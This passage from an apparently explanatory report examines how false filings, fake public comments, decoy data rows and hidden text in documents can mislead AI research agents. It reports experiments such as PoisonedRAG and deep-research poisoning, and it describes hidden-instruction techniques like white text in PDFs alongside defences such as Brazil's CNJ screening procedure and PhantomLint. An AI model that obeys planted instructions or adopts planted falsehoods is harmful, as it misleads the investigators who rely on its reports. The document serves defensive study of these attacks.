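On 14 May 2015, shares in the cosmetics company Avon rose 20 percent after a firm calling itself PTG Capital Partners announced a fake takeover bid on EDGAR, the SEC's public filing system. The SEC (2015) traced the filing to an internet address in Sofia and alleged that a Bulgarian trader, Nedko Nedev, had sold Avon contracts at the inflated price, making only about $5,000 in extra profit. The SEC also alleged that a similarly named firm had made a false EDGAR filing about a chocolate company in 2012.

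In its lawsuit, the SEC described how easily the group had gained access to EDGAR, according to Fortune (2015). Senator Chuck Grassley asked the agency to review its policies and called the scheme evidence of a "systematic vulnerability".

The case ended in March 2020. Two trading firms agreed to pay $1 million in penalties without admitting the allegations, and the court ordered Nedev to pay $470,000 by default judgment, according to the SEC (2020). The SEC dropped PTG from the case because PTG was fictitious, even though it was the named filer of an official document on a government website.

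An agent asked that afternoon who wanted to buy Avon could have quoted the false filing accurately. But the case is a stronger warning for trading software than for auditors, because a trader loses money within minutes, while an investigator usually has time to call the bidder.

### False entries at Companies House and bogus liens

In early 2024, someone filed 800 forms at Companies House stating that 190 companies had repaid secured loans. The register then wrongly showed the lenders' claims on those companies' assets as "satisfied". Companies House removed the false entries overnight between 5 and 6 March and closed the account that had filed them, according to DLA Piper (2024). The law firm knew of no filings from that account after 22 February, so even the latest entries had apparently stood for nearly two weeks. The registrar had only just gained the power to correct them without court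 orders.

*False filings to Companies House 'put appointments and charges at risk'* (2024), by R3, the trade body for insolvency practitioners, reports that one person was probably responsible for the filings. Companies House told the banks' trade association and the Insolvency Service but made no public announcement, so copies of the register made in late February may still wrongly show loans as repaid.

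People had trouble interpreting the episode too. In *The weird Companies House bank fraud* (2024), Tax Policy Associates first explained the filings as a fraud against banks. It later added an update calling that explanation completely wrong and attributing the filings to a "sovereign citizen", a member of a loose movement whose followers believe ordinary law doesn't bind them.

Other false filings invent a whole business. The UK government's *Five companies shut down for filing false and forged accounts* describes companies whose accounts claimed substantial operations but offered no evidence of real trading. Companies House removed the accounts of three of them as forged. Tax Policy Associates, which separately investigated companies with false billion-pound balance sheets, recommended keeping such accounts public under a prominent warning. That would preserve the evidence, but an agent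 reading the figures through a data feed would miss the warning unless the feed included it too.

In the United States, sovereign citizens have used the same weakness against officials by filing liens (legal claims on someone's property as security for a debt) for debts that don't exist. NBC Washington reports that one man filed a $19 million lien against property owned by a federal judge in Nebraska, and that such liens caused officials financial and legal trouble even when the schemes failed. The man received ten years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Georgia Resident Sentenced in Nebraska for Filing False Liens Against Federal Officials*.

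Punishment can take years. TIGTA's *Man Sentenced for Filing False Liens Against Treasury Officials* (2021) describes another man, who filed his liens in 2014 and 2015. A grand jury indicted him in 2019, and a court sentenced him in November 2021. Federal law specifically forbids filing false liens in public records against federal judges and officers, but TRAC, which compiles federal enforcement data, lists only two prosecutions under it for fiscal year 2026.

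Like Elliott's hidden instructions in Connecticut, these liens are aimed at someone other than the filer. An agent checking a judge for conflicts of interest could falsely report a huge undisclosed debt and cite a genuine county record.

These filers deceived people and markets, and the Avon, lien and loan cases came before investigative agents were in common use. These cases show that false statements get into official registers and stay there long enough for others to rely on them, but they are not evidence that anyone has yet planted one to fool an agent.

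### How often charity returns are wrong

Two studies have compared Form 990s with other public documents about the same charities, and both found frequent errors.

US charities may lobby only within limits. In *Misreporting Nonprofit Lobbying Engagement and Expenses*, Prentice (2018) compared the federal returns of all 143 North Carolina charities registered to lobby in the state with their reports to the state for fiscal year 2011. The lobbying costs reported to the IRS should have been at least as high as those reported to the state, because the IRS counts more kinds of lobbying and covers lobbying everywhere. Yet 63 charities, or 44.1 percent, reported more to the state. Of these, 38 reported lobbying costs to the state but no lobbying to the IRS. One charity that Prentice followed for longer told the IRS it did no lobbying from 2007 to 2013 but reported more than $300,000 of it to the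 state.

Keating, Parsons and Roberts (2006), in *Misreporting Fundraising*, compared state reports of the fees telemarketers had kept with the returns of the charities that hired them. In 16 percent of cases, the charity's return for the year listed no fundraising costs, and in another 20 percent it appeared to list too little.

The two studies give different explanations for the misreporting. Prentice suspects that many managers deliberately hid their lobbying, since the errors mostly favored the charities and the IRS rarely checked. Keating and colleagues attribute much of the misreporting to weak accounting, because it was more common at small charities and those without audits. Prentice also found less of it at large, audited charities, which partly fits the weak-accounting explanation.

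Neither study measures how often charities plant false statements, because some of the errors may be honest mistakes. Both samples are unusual, since most charities neither register to lobby nor hire telemarketers. Neither study covers answers about business with relatives, where the motive to lie may be stronger and the evidence harder to find.

The NonProfit Times' *Study Finds Reporting Problems In Fundraising* reports that 37 percent of nonprofits with at least $50,000 in private contributions claimed to have spent nothing on fundraising in 2000, as did more than 18 percent of those that raised $5 million or more. An agent that ranked charities by fundraising efficiency would have put these nonprofits at the top.

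### PoisonedRAG

Experiments on planted falsehoods began with systems much simpler than today's agents. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked programs that run one search, give the results to a model and return its answer. For each question, they chose a false answer, for instance that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and planted five short texts supporting it among 2,681,468 genuine ones. The model gave the false answer to 97 percent of the questions.

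Each planted text had two parts. One made the text resemble the question, so that the search would return it. The other stated the false answer so that a model given only that text would repeat it. The attackers could not read the collection, test the search or query the model. Zou and colleagues noted that planted instructions are easier to detect, which was one reason they used false information instead.

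A large collection offers little protection, as Chang and colleagues also found, because five planted texts can take up all the results if the search returns only five passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG works only when the planted texts outnumber the correct ones in the results. That requirement would be a serious obstacle for someone lying about the head of OpenAI, whose name appears in a great many documents.

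If the Marrow Bay fund has given the same false answer for ten years, a search could return ten copies of it and no correct answer.

### Agents that search and compare

Newer agents run many searches and can compare sources, which might help them notice a lone false document. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested this on 100 research tasks. They wrote a false conclusion for each task and produced documents supporting it. The 5,933 documents contained no instructions. They then inserted some of the documents into the results of live web searches by two open research agents, each run on three models.

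Without the planted documents, none of the agents' reports reached the false conclusions. With one planted document per task, an average of 54.7 percent did. The researchers counted a report only if it endorsed the false conclusion, not if it only quoted or rebutted it. Adding more documents made little difference, with averages of 61.0 percent for three documents and 58.3 percent for five.

The documents' appearance mattered more. Documents that looked like research papers from prestigious institutions succeeded 61.0 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for those that looked like social media posts. Google's Gemini Deep Research, which was given the documents as files, was more sensitive to the supposed source. It adopted 54 percent of the false conclusions when the institution seemed prestigious and 8 percent when it seemed obscure. Zhu and colleagues didn't test official filings,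 but agents could plausibly trust a signed tax return on a government website as much as a research paper.

Timing had the largest effect. The agents adopted the false document's conclusion 40.5 percent of the time when they saw it at the start, and 85.5 percent of the time when they saw it just before writing the report. Further research apparently gives an agent a chance to find something that contradicts the document, but this is of little use to an investigator whose only source is a tax return.

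The most troubling result is that the agents adopted conclusions that a direct check would have exposed. The team had asked five models with web search to check each document on its own, and kept only documents that all five called misleading. Three of those five models also powered the agents. But this selection meant that the test included only falsehoods that a web search could expose. Marrow Bay's "no" might survive such a check, so the experiment may understate the problem for obscure facts about small organisations.

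In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether false claims are more persuasive when they are packaged more convincingly. They added 770 pages promoting invented brands to 72,039 genuine web pages, about 1% of the total, and had ten models answer 120 shopping questions. In one version, the planted pages only asserted the claim; in the most elaborate, they also included ratings, certificates and test reports that seemed to confirm it.

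The table shows how often an agent recommended an invented brand after seeing it, counting even mild recommendations. In the last column, the researchers had also told the agent to be cautious about what it read.

| Model | Bare claim | Claim with apparent support | Apparent support, cautious agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 51.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | 46.8% | 42.9% |
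| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 35.9% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 31.7% | 23.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 59.7% | 69.4% | 60.3% |
| Average of all ten models | 43.4% | 51.0% | 38.8% |

A filer can easily produce this kind of support. Marrow Bay could file a conflict-of-interest policy, minutes recording that the board had reviewed its suppliers, and an annual report praising its governance. These would look like separate sources that agree, although one person might have written them all.

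The agents seldom looked for independent evidence. In runs where they had seen the invented brand, they found independent evidence about it roughly 2 percent of the time, or 17 percent when told to be cautious. Bi and colleagues conclude that agents have trouble changing their minds after a check, but their results are at least as much evidence of a shortage of checks. Agents told to be cautious accepted a brand and then found independent evidence about it in only 23 runs, and they dropped the brand in 17 of those.

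Bi and colleagues found that two models made fewer false recommendations when they could search several times than when they were limited to one search. Turning on the models' step-by-step reasoning also lowered the rate of false recommendations, by 9 to 20 percentage points. Stronger models have come out since, so current rates may be lower, but rates varied widely between models of similar age, so an investigator should probably test the one she uses.

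Both experiments inserted the false pages for the agents to find. An attacker on the open web has to get agents to find the false text without that help, and *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) shows one way. Agents asked about the same topic kept returning to the same few pages on sites such as Reddit and Wikipedia. In the experiment, adding as few as 13 words to one of those pages was enough for agents to retrieve the text in 57 to 76 percent of runs on a topic and to cite it in 38 to 51 percent of reports. A charity's Form 990 is a similarly predictable source for agents investigating the charity, which can put false statements there directly because it writes the form.

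*Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such attacks, suggests measuring an attacker's strength by how many entries they can insert in each round of searching, rather than in total. By that measure, a small charity is a strong attacker, because its own filings will probably turn up in every round.

### Eavescasting and the gullibility problem

A document can mislead an agent even if its author never sent it to a public office. Akselrad and Proctor use "eavescasting" to mean writing an apparently private document, such as a company memo, while keeping in mind outsiders who may read it after a lawsuit.

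Akselrad and Proctor trace the tobacco industry's habit of guarded writing to the 1970s. A 1970 change to the federal court rules widened what opponents could demand in a lawsuit, and cigarette makers began to require guarded language in memos and reports. As a result, they wrote even in private papers that "smoking is an adult custom only". Akselrad and Proctor regard this as a calculated show of concern, but INDRA, their AI tool for searching industry archives, may treat it as sincere.

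They call this the gullibility problem, or the mafia problem. INDRA correctly identifies the veiled threat in a remark that it would be a shame if something happened to Jonny's car, but that threat is a cliché that presumably appears many times in the model's training data. A dull sentence in a company memo contains far fewer clues to a hidden meaning.

In one test, the researchers gave INDRA extracts from more than a hundred issues of Exxon's employee magazines. INDRA concluded that Exxon had treated climate as "an actively debated but taken-seriously physical phenomenon". Historians have documented that Exxon was by then campaigning against the scientific consensus. The model reported the company's message to its staff as the company's belief.

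INDRA has unusually strict safeguards against invention. A separate program compares each quotation with the source, and in one set of tests none of its 3,643 quotations was fabricated. This check did not prevent the Exxon mistake, because the quoted words were Exxon's. Another safeguard may have made the mistake worse. INDRA keeps the model away from outside sources to avoid contaminating the evidence, so if a user loads only a company's own magazines, the model has little that could contradict them.

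Akselrad and Proctor give examples of gullibility but no rate, so nobody can say how often it distorts INDRA's answers. Proctor also testifies as an expert for people suing cigarette makers, and some readers might interpret an ambiguous memo more generously than he does. But the difficulty doesn't depend on his reading of any one memo. Investigators trust internal papers because their writers seem to be speaking freely, and a writer who expects a lawsuit can exploit that trust. Unlike the false "no" on a tax form, the resulting memo may contain no checkable statement.

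### Would a person do any better?

People fall for the same things, as traders did with the Avon bid, and Akselrad and Proctor admit that human researchers are gullible too. Zhu and colleagues, like Bi and colleagues, compared agents with other agents and not with human researchers given the same documents, so a 54.7 percent rate doesn't show that a reporter would have done better.

But a reporter usually opens a small charity's return because something has already made her suspicious, such as a call from a former employee. She reads the "no" in light of what she has heard about the caterer. An agent working through every charity in a state has no such tip, and it treats the answer as one more piece of data.

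An agent that relies on what filers report can flag honest filers and clear dishonest ones. Suppose it screens 10,000 charities for business with relatives. Of the 300 that do such business, 240 disclose it on the form and 60 falsely answer "no". The agent will flag the 240 and clear the 60. If the investigator reads only the flagged returns because she can't read all 10,000, she will have no chance to catch the false answers. The agent's list might look excellent to her, because every charity on it did do business with relatives.

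Errors are also harder to correct when an agent copies records in bulk. A reporter who believes one false entry may publish one wrong story and correct it, but an agent that copied the British register in February 2024 could have carried 800 false entries into reports on 190 companies, for investigators who never saw the register. Several newsrooms using the same model and copy would all make the same mistake, and their matching reports would look like independent confirmation.

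On the other hand, an agent can make comparisons that people rarely have time for. Prentice entered data by hand from more than 2,100 scanned forms to check 143 charities in one state for one year. If an agent is told to treat the return as a claim to test, it could attempt the same comparison for every state that publishes lobbying reports, and would probably catch many charities that no human would have checked.

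That depends on a second record, preferably one that the charity didn't write. North Carolina has one for lobbying because the state also collects reports from the lobbyists. Family ties are harder to check. Even if the company register shows that the caterer's owner and Marrow Bay's director share a surname, someone would still have to find out whether the two men are brothers.

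## Mass comments and altered datasets that distort totals

Investigators often ask an agent for a total or a comparison, such as how many people opposed a rule or which of a city's contracts cost far more than the rest. Someone can distort the answer with entries that each look harmless.

Suppose 1,000 people comment on a draft rule and 600 of them support it. An opponent then submits 500 fake comments against it. Support falls from 60 percent to 40 percent without the opponent altering any genuine comment. An agent that correctly labels all 1,500 comments as for or against will report that most commenters oppose the rule. An opponent would need only 201 fake comments to bring support below 50 percent.

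An agent searching a large docket may miss a single planted comment, but an agent counting the comments has to read them all, including the fakes.

### Fake comments on net neutrality

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on repealing the net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake (Arbel, 2021, *New York Attorney General*).

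Broadband for America, an industry group, spent $4.2 million on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments for repeal, or about 50 cents per comment. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million fake comments against repeal, and the office could not trace another 1.6 million on that side. About 52% of the fake comments therefore opposed repeal. Only about one comment in five was genuine, so a tally of the docket would mostly have counted fakes.

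The industry campaign hired lead generators, marketing firms that collect people's contact details. These firms copied names and addresses they already had and claimed that the people had agreed to take part. One firm used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. An agency that only checked whether the commenters existed would have accepted many of these comments.

The Attorney General's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had "direct knowledge of fraud" and concluded that they had not broken New York law. In 2021, three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million. Three more firms agreed to pay $615,000 two years later, according to Insurance Journal (2023).

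Farrell and Schneier argue in *Grassroots' Bot Campaigns are Coming* that investigators detected the scheme because it was relatively crude, and that AI can now produce huge numbers of comments that seem genuine.

### The emails to Southern California's air regulator

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 against rules that would have put fees on new gas furnaces and water heaters and set sales targets for electric ones. The board had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules, while most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

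Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a Los Angeles Times investigation, traces the emails to CiviClick, a Washington company that calls itself "the first and best AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, had hired CiviClick. He is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include the parent company of the region's gas utility.

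The headline overstates the evidence. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, has since denied using AI in this campaign, but confirmed that the company offers clients AI tools for personalising messages. According to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*, the air district considered the emails suspect but did not definitively conclude that AI had written them.

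Whether the named people agreed to send the emails matters more to anyone counting opinions. The district's staff contacted 172 of them, and five replied. Two confirmed their emails, and three knew nothing about the emails sent in their names. Even if those five were a random sample, the true share who knew nothing could be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent. They probably weren't a random sample, since people who never wrote to the district may be more likely to answer a puzzling message from its staff, or more likely to delete it as spam.

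Staff were also suspicious because several messages came from the same CiviClick address but appeared to be from different people, and because one email thanked the district's executive officer, Wayne Nastri, for opposing a rule that his own agency had written. In North Carolina, two county commissioners replied to CiviClick emails supporting a gas pipeline, and the supposed senders didn't know what the commissioners were talking about. Klink says his campaign educated people about the rules and made it easy for them to write to the board, and some of the 20,000 surely did intend to write.

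It is also hard to say how much the emails affected the outcome. Insiders told the Los Angeles Times that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. But almost 40 local governments also opposed the rules, according to Klink, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances.

A similar dispute followed in the San Francisco Bay Area, where ten people named as senders of emails against air-quality rules said they never sent them. The campaign used another company that advertises AI, but the coalition behind it says it did not use AI, according to Star-Telegram's *Los Angeles Times commentary correction*. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the group claimed victory after regulators recommended delaying the rules.

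An outside investigator would struggle to repeat even the district's small check. The Los Angeles Times used public records requests to trace the emails. GSA withholds email addresses entered in the Regulations.gov comment form, so an agent reading the docket will find contact details only where commenters included them in the comment or an attachment.

### How agencies group duplicates

Agencies have long received form letters, so they have software that groups comments with similar wording. One common method splits each comment into overlapping three-word sequences, then divides the number of sequences that two comments share by the number of distinct sequences found in either.

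For example, "Please reject this rule because new heaters cost too much" and the same sentence with "far too much" share six of 11 runs, for a score of 0.55. In a full-page letter, one added word would barely lower the score. "My family can't afford another appliance, so vote no" makes nearly the same point but shares no runs with either sentence, so it scores zero. A language model can write 500 such variants in minutes, and software that compares wording would treat them as 500 separate comments. Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's first months, predicted that varied comments would strain agencies' grouping tools and slow rulemaking.

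Grouping also affects the total that an outsider sees. When the EPA receives near-identical letters from a mass campaign, it posts one sample and states how many it received. Suppose it receives the 1,000 genuine comments and 500 fakes from the earlier example. If the fakes are identical, the EPA posts only one of them, so the docket has 600 supporting entries and 401 opposing ones, and support stays at almost 60 percent. If an AI model has varied the fakes, the EPA posts all 500, and support falls to 40 percent.

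But grouping can also make a genuine majority look like a minority. If 400 of the 600 real supporters signed the same form letter, the docket would show their letters as one entry. An agent that counted entries would find 201 in favour and 400 against, or 33 percent support, even with no fakes. The agent could avoid this by using the total number of letters in each campaign, but it would then also count all 500 identical fakes.

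Software could instead group comments by meaning, using the same lists of numbers as similarity search. This would catch many AI-written variants, but it would also group comments from 500 neighbours who independently worry about the price of a heater. The text alone can't show whether one person or 500 people wrote the comments.

A California bill, SB 1159, would let public agencies ignore AI-generated comments. Agencies would still have to identify those comments, and detection tools make mistakes. Many people also use chatbots to express their own views. Brookings points out that federal law requires only that the commenter be a person, no matter who or what drafted the comment.

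### Agencies that use AI to read comments

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a generative AI tool to classify each commenter as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment, according to *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026).

In July 2023, the CDC began its project to analyze the stance of public comments with generative AI, starting with comments on a quarantine rule. *Using Generative AI for Stance Analysis of Public Comments*, an entry in the health department's (HHS) list of AI projects, explains that a classifier trained on one rule's comments may not work on the next rule's, whereas a generative model can handle any subject. The entry also lists documentation of the training and evaluation data as missing or unavailable,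 so outsiders have little basis for judging how often the labels are right.

An EPA regional office is testing a tool that summarises comments and drafts responses, according to National Law Review's *An Assessment of EPA's Progress in Deploying Artificial Intelligence in Regulatory Decision-Making* (2026). The EPA stated on its page for commenters in October 2025 that humans draft the responses, which is hard to reconcile with this test. A second tool, meant to pick out the substantive parts of comments, was not yet in use in April 2026.

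The Education Department also appears to have used AI to review and answer comments, according to a lawsuit described in *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo from Public Citizen, an advocacy group that opposes AI in rulemaking. At the local level, a consultant for Tucson's school district used ChatGPT to summarise residents' feedback on proposed school closures (Blaser, 2026, *TUSD consultant used AI to parse school closure feedback*).

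Staff have mixed feelings about these tools. *AI and Public Comment* (Erickson, 2026) draws on 26 interviews about state and federal agencies, mostly in Oregon and Washington. Staff worried about accuracy, lost nuance, answers that change from one run to the next, and the time needed to check those answers. The paper's list of their concerns does not include manipulation by commenters.

One interviewee uses AI only to find where to look, then reads the letters. This limits the harm from fake comments, because the tool produces no total and the reader may notice that 40 letters in a row make the same odd claim. A tool that labels each comment "support" or "oppose" makes it easy to add up the labels without reading the letters.

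### Comments are not votes

Agency officials can reasonably reply that the fall from 60 to 40 percent shouldn't matter. US rulemaking law requires agencies to consider relevant evidence and arguments, but it doesn't require them to follow the majority. The EPA tells commenters that the process "is not a vote" and that it often learns more from one well-supported comment than from a thousand form letters. Steven Balla, who studies rulemaking, told Federal News Network that nearly all officials say rulemaking isn't a plebiscite.

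On this view, an agency that receives the same complaint about cost 500 times has to answer it only once. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, a law review article, calls the outrage over fake net neutrality comments "over-wrought" and attributes it to a misunderstanding of what comments are for. It agrees, however, that agencies should try to filter out fakes.

The reply works best for career staff at federal agencies, who must give reasons that a court will accept. Even at those agencies, the National Academy of Public Administration concedes, the number of comments may affect decision-makers on some issues. The reply works less well for a regional board with elected members, such as the one in Southern California, where Klink credited the volume of emails with "turning the tide".

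It also offers little protection to an outside investigator's agent, which has no legal duty to ignore numbers. A reporter may well ask it what the public thought of a rule. Even an agent that avoids percentages may write that "most commenters worried about cost", which still relies on a count. Even genuine comments are a poor measure of public opinion, because the people who write them are not a representative sample. An agent should therefore describe its figure as a share of comments received, not of the public.

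Brookings warns that someone could also use AI to write fake comments based on invented scientific data. An agent that ignores the number of comments and looks for the best-supported arguments might give an invented study more weight than 600 sincere letters. Agency staff usually try to verify such claims, but they have less time for each one when thousands of comments seem to contain new evidence.

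### Who can change a dataset

A reporting body, such as a town hall that uploads its own purchases, writes its own entries in the dataset. Putting a purchase in the wrong category is less risky than entering a false price, because the supplier's invoice shows the real price. If the town lists a catering contract under "emergency supplies", an agent may compare its price with those of tents and generators, and the town can later call the label a mistake.

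Some datasets also take entries from the public, as the US database of suspected vaccine side effects does. These contributors usually can't edit other people's entries, but they may be able to add many of their own. Someone who broke into the publisher's computers could change any entry, but that would be a serious crime, and the published data would no longer match the originals that reporting bodies still hold.

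A dataset's publisher can change any row without breaking into the system, and can also change the log that should record the edit. The best evidence that publishers sometimes make such changes without telling anyone comes from US health data.

In *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, a study in The Lancet, Freilich and Kesselheim (2025) looked for changes to 232 federal health datasets in early 2025. They compared each dataset with an archived version, according to The Journalist's Resource's *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*. *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a post on a forum for users of federal data, quotes their finding that agencies had substantially altered 114 of the datasets, or 49 percent. In 106 of these, the agencies had replaced the word "gender" with "sex". They had logged or otherwise indicated the change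 for only 15 of the 114.

That leaves 99 datasets with unannounced changes, slightly fewer than the "more than 100" reported in *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* (Dolan, 2025).

The agencies did not explain these changes, but Freilich and Kesselheim suggest that the agencies may have been carrying out a presidential directive to remove messages that promote "gender ideology". The changes were not attacks on AI. The study covers health data during an unusual few months, so it can't show how often publishers alter other datasets. Its main figures also don't show that anyone changed the numbers in the rows.

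Renaming a column can mislead an agent even if its values stay the same. If a survey asked people for their gender and the publisher renames the column "sex", the agent will report the responses as data on sex, which the survey didn't ask about. It might also treat the old and new columns as different measurements and find a false break in the data.

Publishers can also remove whole datasets. The CDC took down 203 of its 1,519 online datasets between 21 January and 11 February 2025, according to *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government*. One of them, which gave deaths from heart disease by county, disappeared on 31 January and returned on 10 February with "gender" changed to "sex". An agent that searched the site between those dates could have reported that no such data existed. To notice either kind of change, an investigator needs an earlier copy, or a version record that someone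 other than the publisher keeps.

### How decoy rows hide an expensive contract

Agents that audit spending often look for outliers, which are values far from the rest. A common rule flags any price above this threshold:

threshold = mean + 3 × standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the prices spread around their mean, or average. Suppose a city publishes 100 contracts for similar work, priced in thousands of dollars. Ninety-nine of them average 100, with a standard deviation of 10. The last one went to the mayor's cousin and cost 160. Across all 100 contracts the mean is 100.6 and the standard deviation is 11.6, so the threshold is about 135 and the agent flags the cousin's contract.

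Now suppose an official adds five decoy rows, each showing a contract for 300. The mean rises only to 110.1, but the standard deviation jumps to 43.9 because its formula squares each price's distance from the mean, which makes distant values count heavily. The threshold rises to about 242, so the agent flags the five decoys but misses the 160, an effect statisticians call masking.

A single decoy row at 300 would have been enough to hide the cousin's contract, because it would have raised the threshold to about 171.

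A rule based on the median, the middle value when the prices are in order, is much harder to manipulate. The agent finds the median price, about 100. It then measures how far each price is from the median and takes the median of those distances, which is about 7 if the 99 ordinary prices follow a bell curve. Multiplying this by 1.48 gives a figure comparable to the standard deviation, and the agent flags any price more than three times that figure above the median.

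| Rule | Threshold with no decoys | With one decoy at 300 | With five decoys at 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean plus three standard deviations | About 135 | About 171 | About 242 |
| Median plus three scaled median distances | About 130 | About 131 | About 133 |

With the median rule, the agent flags the contract priced at 160 every time. Adding five decoys at the top of the list moves the midpoint by only two or three places, whether they cost 300 or 3 million. The agent also flags the decoys, so the investigator has six contracts to examine.

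The decoys are risky for the official even under the weaker rule, because an investigator will open those rows first. The official might call them typing errors and delete them. If the investigator then reruns the test, the threshold drops back to 135 and the cousin's contract stands out, so the trick works only if she treats the first list as final.

The median can also be manipulated, most easily when the comparison group is small. Hiding the cousin's contract from this rule would take about 40 decoys at 300, and that many would be conspicuous among 100 real contracts. But the Brazilian audit court's price-checking system can compare a purchase with as few as three similar ones, and two false prices would be enough to set the median of three.

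Decoys are unnecessary if most contracts are already overpriced. If 60 of the city's 100 contracts had gone to the mayor's relatives at 160, the median would be 160 and none of the 60 would look unusual. The agent would need prices from another city to detect the overpayment.

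## Screening documents for hidden text

Software can find most hidden text by comparing the characters stored in a file with what a person would see on the page. Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees court administration, has set out a procedure for court software to do this. An investigator could follow the same steps with any PDF.

### The Brazilian procedure

The council unanimously approved a technical note on hidden commands on 9 June 2026, four weeks after the Parauapebas ruling. Rodrigo Badaró, the member who presented it, argued in CNJ's *Nota Técnica* (2026) that judges and their staff need technical means to spot, isolate and document an attempt at manipulation, and that declaring that a human still makes the decision isn't enough.

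CNJ's *Nota Técnica N. 2635739* (2026) puts the first defence at the point where software extracts text from a filing. Suppose the Marrow Bay Relief Fund files its catering contracts as an exhibit, with a paragraph of white letters on page 3. The software should record each passage's font size, colour, contrast with the background, position, layer and opacity, and whether anything covers it. It should then separate text a reader would ordinarily see from suspect text, such as tiny or white letters, comments, unusual metadata and anything outside the visible page.

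The software gives the model only the ordinarily visible text as its main source. It stores the white paragraph separately, with its page number and the reason for setting it aside, so that a person can review it. The model therefore summarises the contracts, and the investigator learns that page 3 contains a hidden paragraph.

CNJ would prefer a separate program to do the screening, so that the tool that writes the answer never handles the raw file. It places separating suspect text at the second of three maturity levels, after basics such as logs and human oversight. A Brazilian court that has reached only the first level may still be sending hidden text to its model.

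Checking the recorded size, colour and position of the letters would not reveal an altered font lookup table, because all three are normal. Software has to examine the page as displayed to detect the changed words.

### Why silent deletion destroys evidence

CNJ advises courts not to discard suspect text without a record. The state court in Rondônia requires its AI systems to convert documents to plain text first, which strips out the metadata, according to TJRO's *Segurança de sistemas de Inteligência Artificial no contexto judiciário* (2025). *O fenômeno do prompt oculto como nova modalidade de litigância de má-fé* (2026), from CIJMG, an advisory centre of the state courts in Minas Gerais, suggests filters that remove hidden text and suspicious formatting.

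Converting a document to plain text removes instructions from the metadata, but it may keep Marrow Bay's white paragraph and lose the evidence that anyone hid it. A filter that removes the paragraph protects the model but also hides the attempt from the user, who gets a clean summary and has no reason to open the original exhibit, which the court still holds. An investigator loses more, because a charity hiding instructions to AI systems in a court exhibit is itself a story. If an archive keeps only the cleaned text, she can't use that copy to prove what the charity did.

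Silent deletion also hides the filter's mistakes, and a filer could exploit them. Marrow Bay might disclose its payment to the director's brother in very small print. If the filter drops small print, the agent will miss the payment, but the fund can still truthfully say it disclosed it.

CNJ therefore recommends that courts keep a hash of the relevant passages, which is a short code calculated from the text. In practice, any change to the text changes the code, so a reviewer can later show that nobody has altered the passage. When software detects a hidden command, the court should also note in the case record the document, the kind of hidden content, the action taken and the time. Both sides can then respond, and the judge decides on any penalty.

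### How PhantomLint works

Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, built PhantomLint to find hidden text worded like an instruction to an AI model. The program is free to download.

One screening method first turns on a PDF's hidden layers and enlarges its pages, so that it can also extract text from those layers and from beyond the original page edges. It then divides the text into blocks and uses a small embedding model to compare each block with ten stock phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions or approve a paper.

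If a block looks suspicious, PhantomLint makes an image of the small area of the page that contains it, blurs faint letters so that OCR is less likely to pick them up, and runs OCR on the image. It then lists the words that are in the text layer but missing from the OCR result. If any of these are among the suspicious words, it reports a hidden instruction.

Running OCR on a small area instead of the whole page matters when a document also quotes such instructions openly. If a page showed the same command once in black and once in white, OCR of the whole page would find every word in the black copy, and the white copy would go unnoticed.

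PhantomLint found the hidden instruction in all 26 files that Murray made to test different hiding methods. It also found one in each of 113 real documents, mostly résumés and research papers, and did not flag six others whose instructions were visible. The perfect score on real documents is only weak evidence that PhantomLint would work on public records, because Murray found most of those documents by searching Google for known phrases, several of which closely resemble the phrases PhantomLint looks for. It might miss an instruction to leave out a supplier if the wording were new.

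To measure false alarms, Murray ran the program on 3,257 papers accepted for a machine-learning conference in 2025. It flagged three, all wrongly, for a false-alarm rate of about 0.092 percent. The OCR failed on letters outside the English alphabet in two of them and on deliberately tiny print in the third. With only three false alarms, the true rate for such papers could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.27 percent, and it may well be higher for old court scans.

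Murray chose that conference because its organisers had found hidden instructions in accepted papers, yet PhantomLint found none. The papers' writers may have removed the instructions from the final versions. But Murray could not measure how many PhantomLint missed, because nobody knew which papers contained them.

The program took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop. At that speed, a million documents would take one such laptop more than two years, or a hundred laptops about eight days.

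### Comparing the whole text layer with OCR

PhantomLint saves time by running OCR only on blocks with suspicious wording. It would probably have missed the legal argument hidden in the Supreme Federal Court petition, because that argument contained no typical command.

A screener could instead run OCR on every page and report any stored words that don't appear on the page, whatever they mean. This would catch the hidden argument, as well as a hidden falsehood or a word swapped through an altered font.

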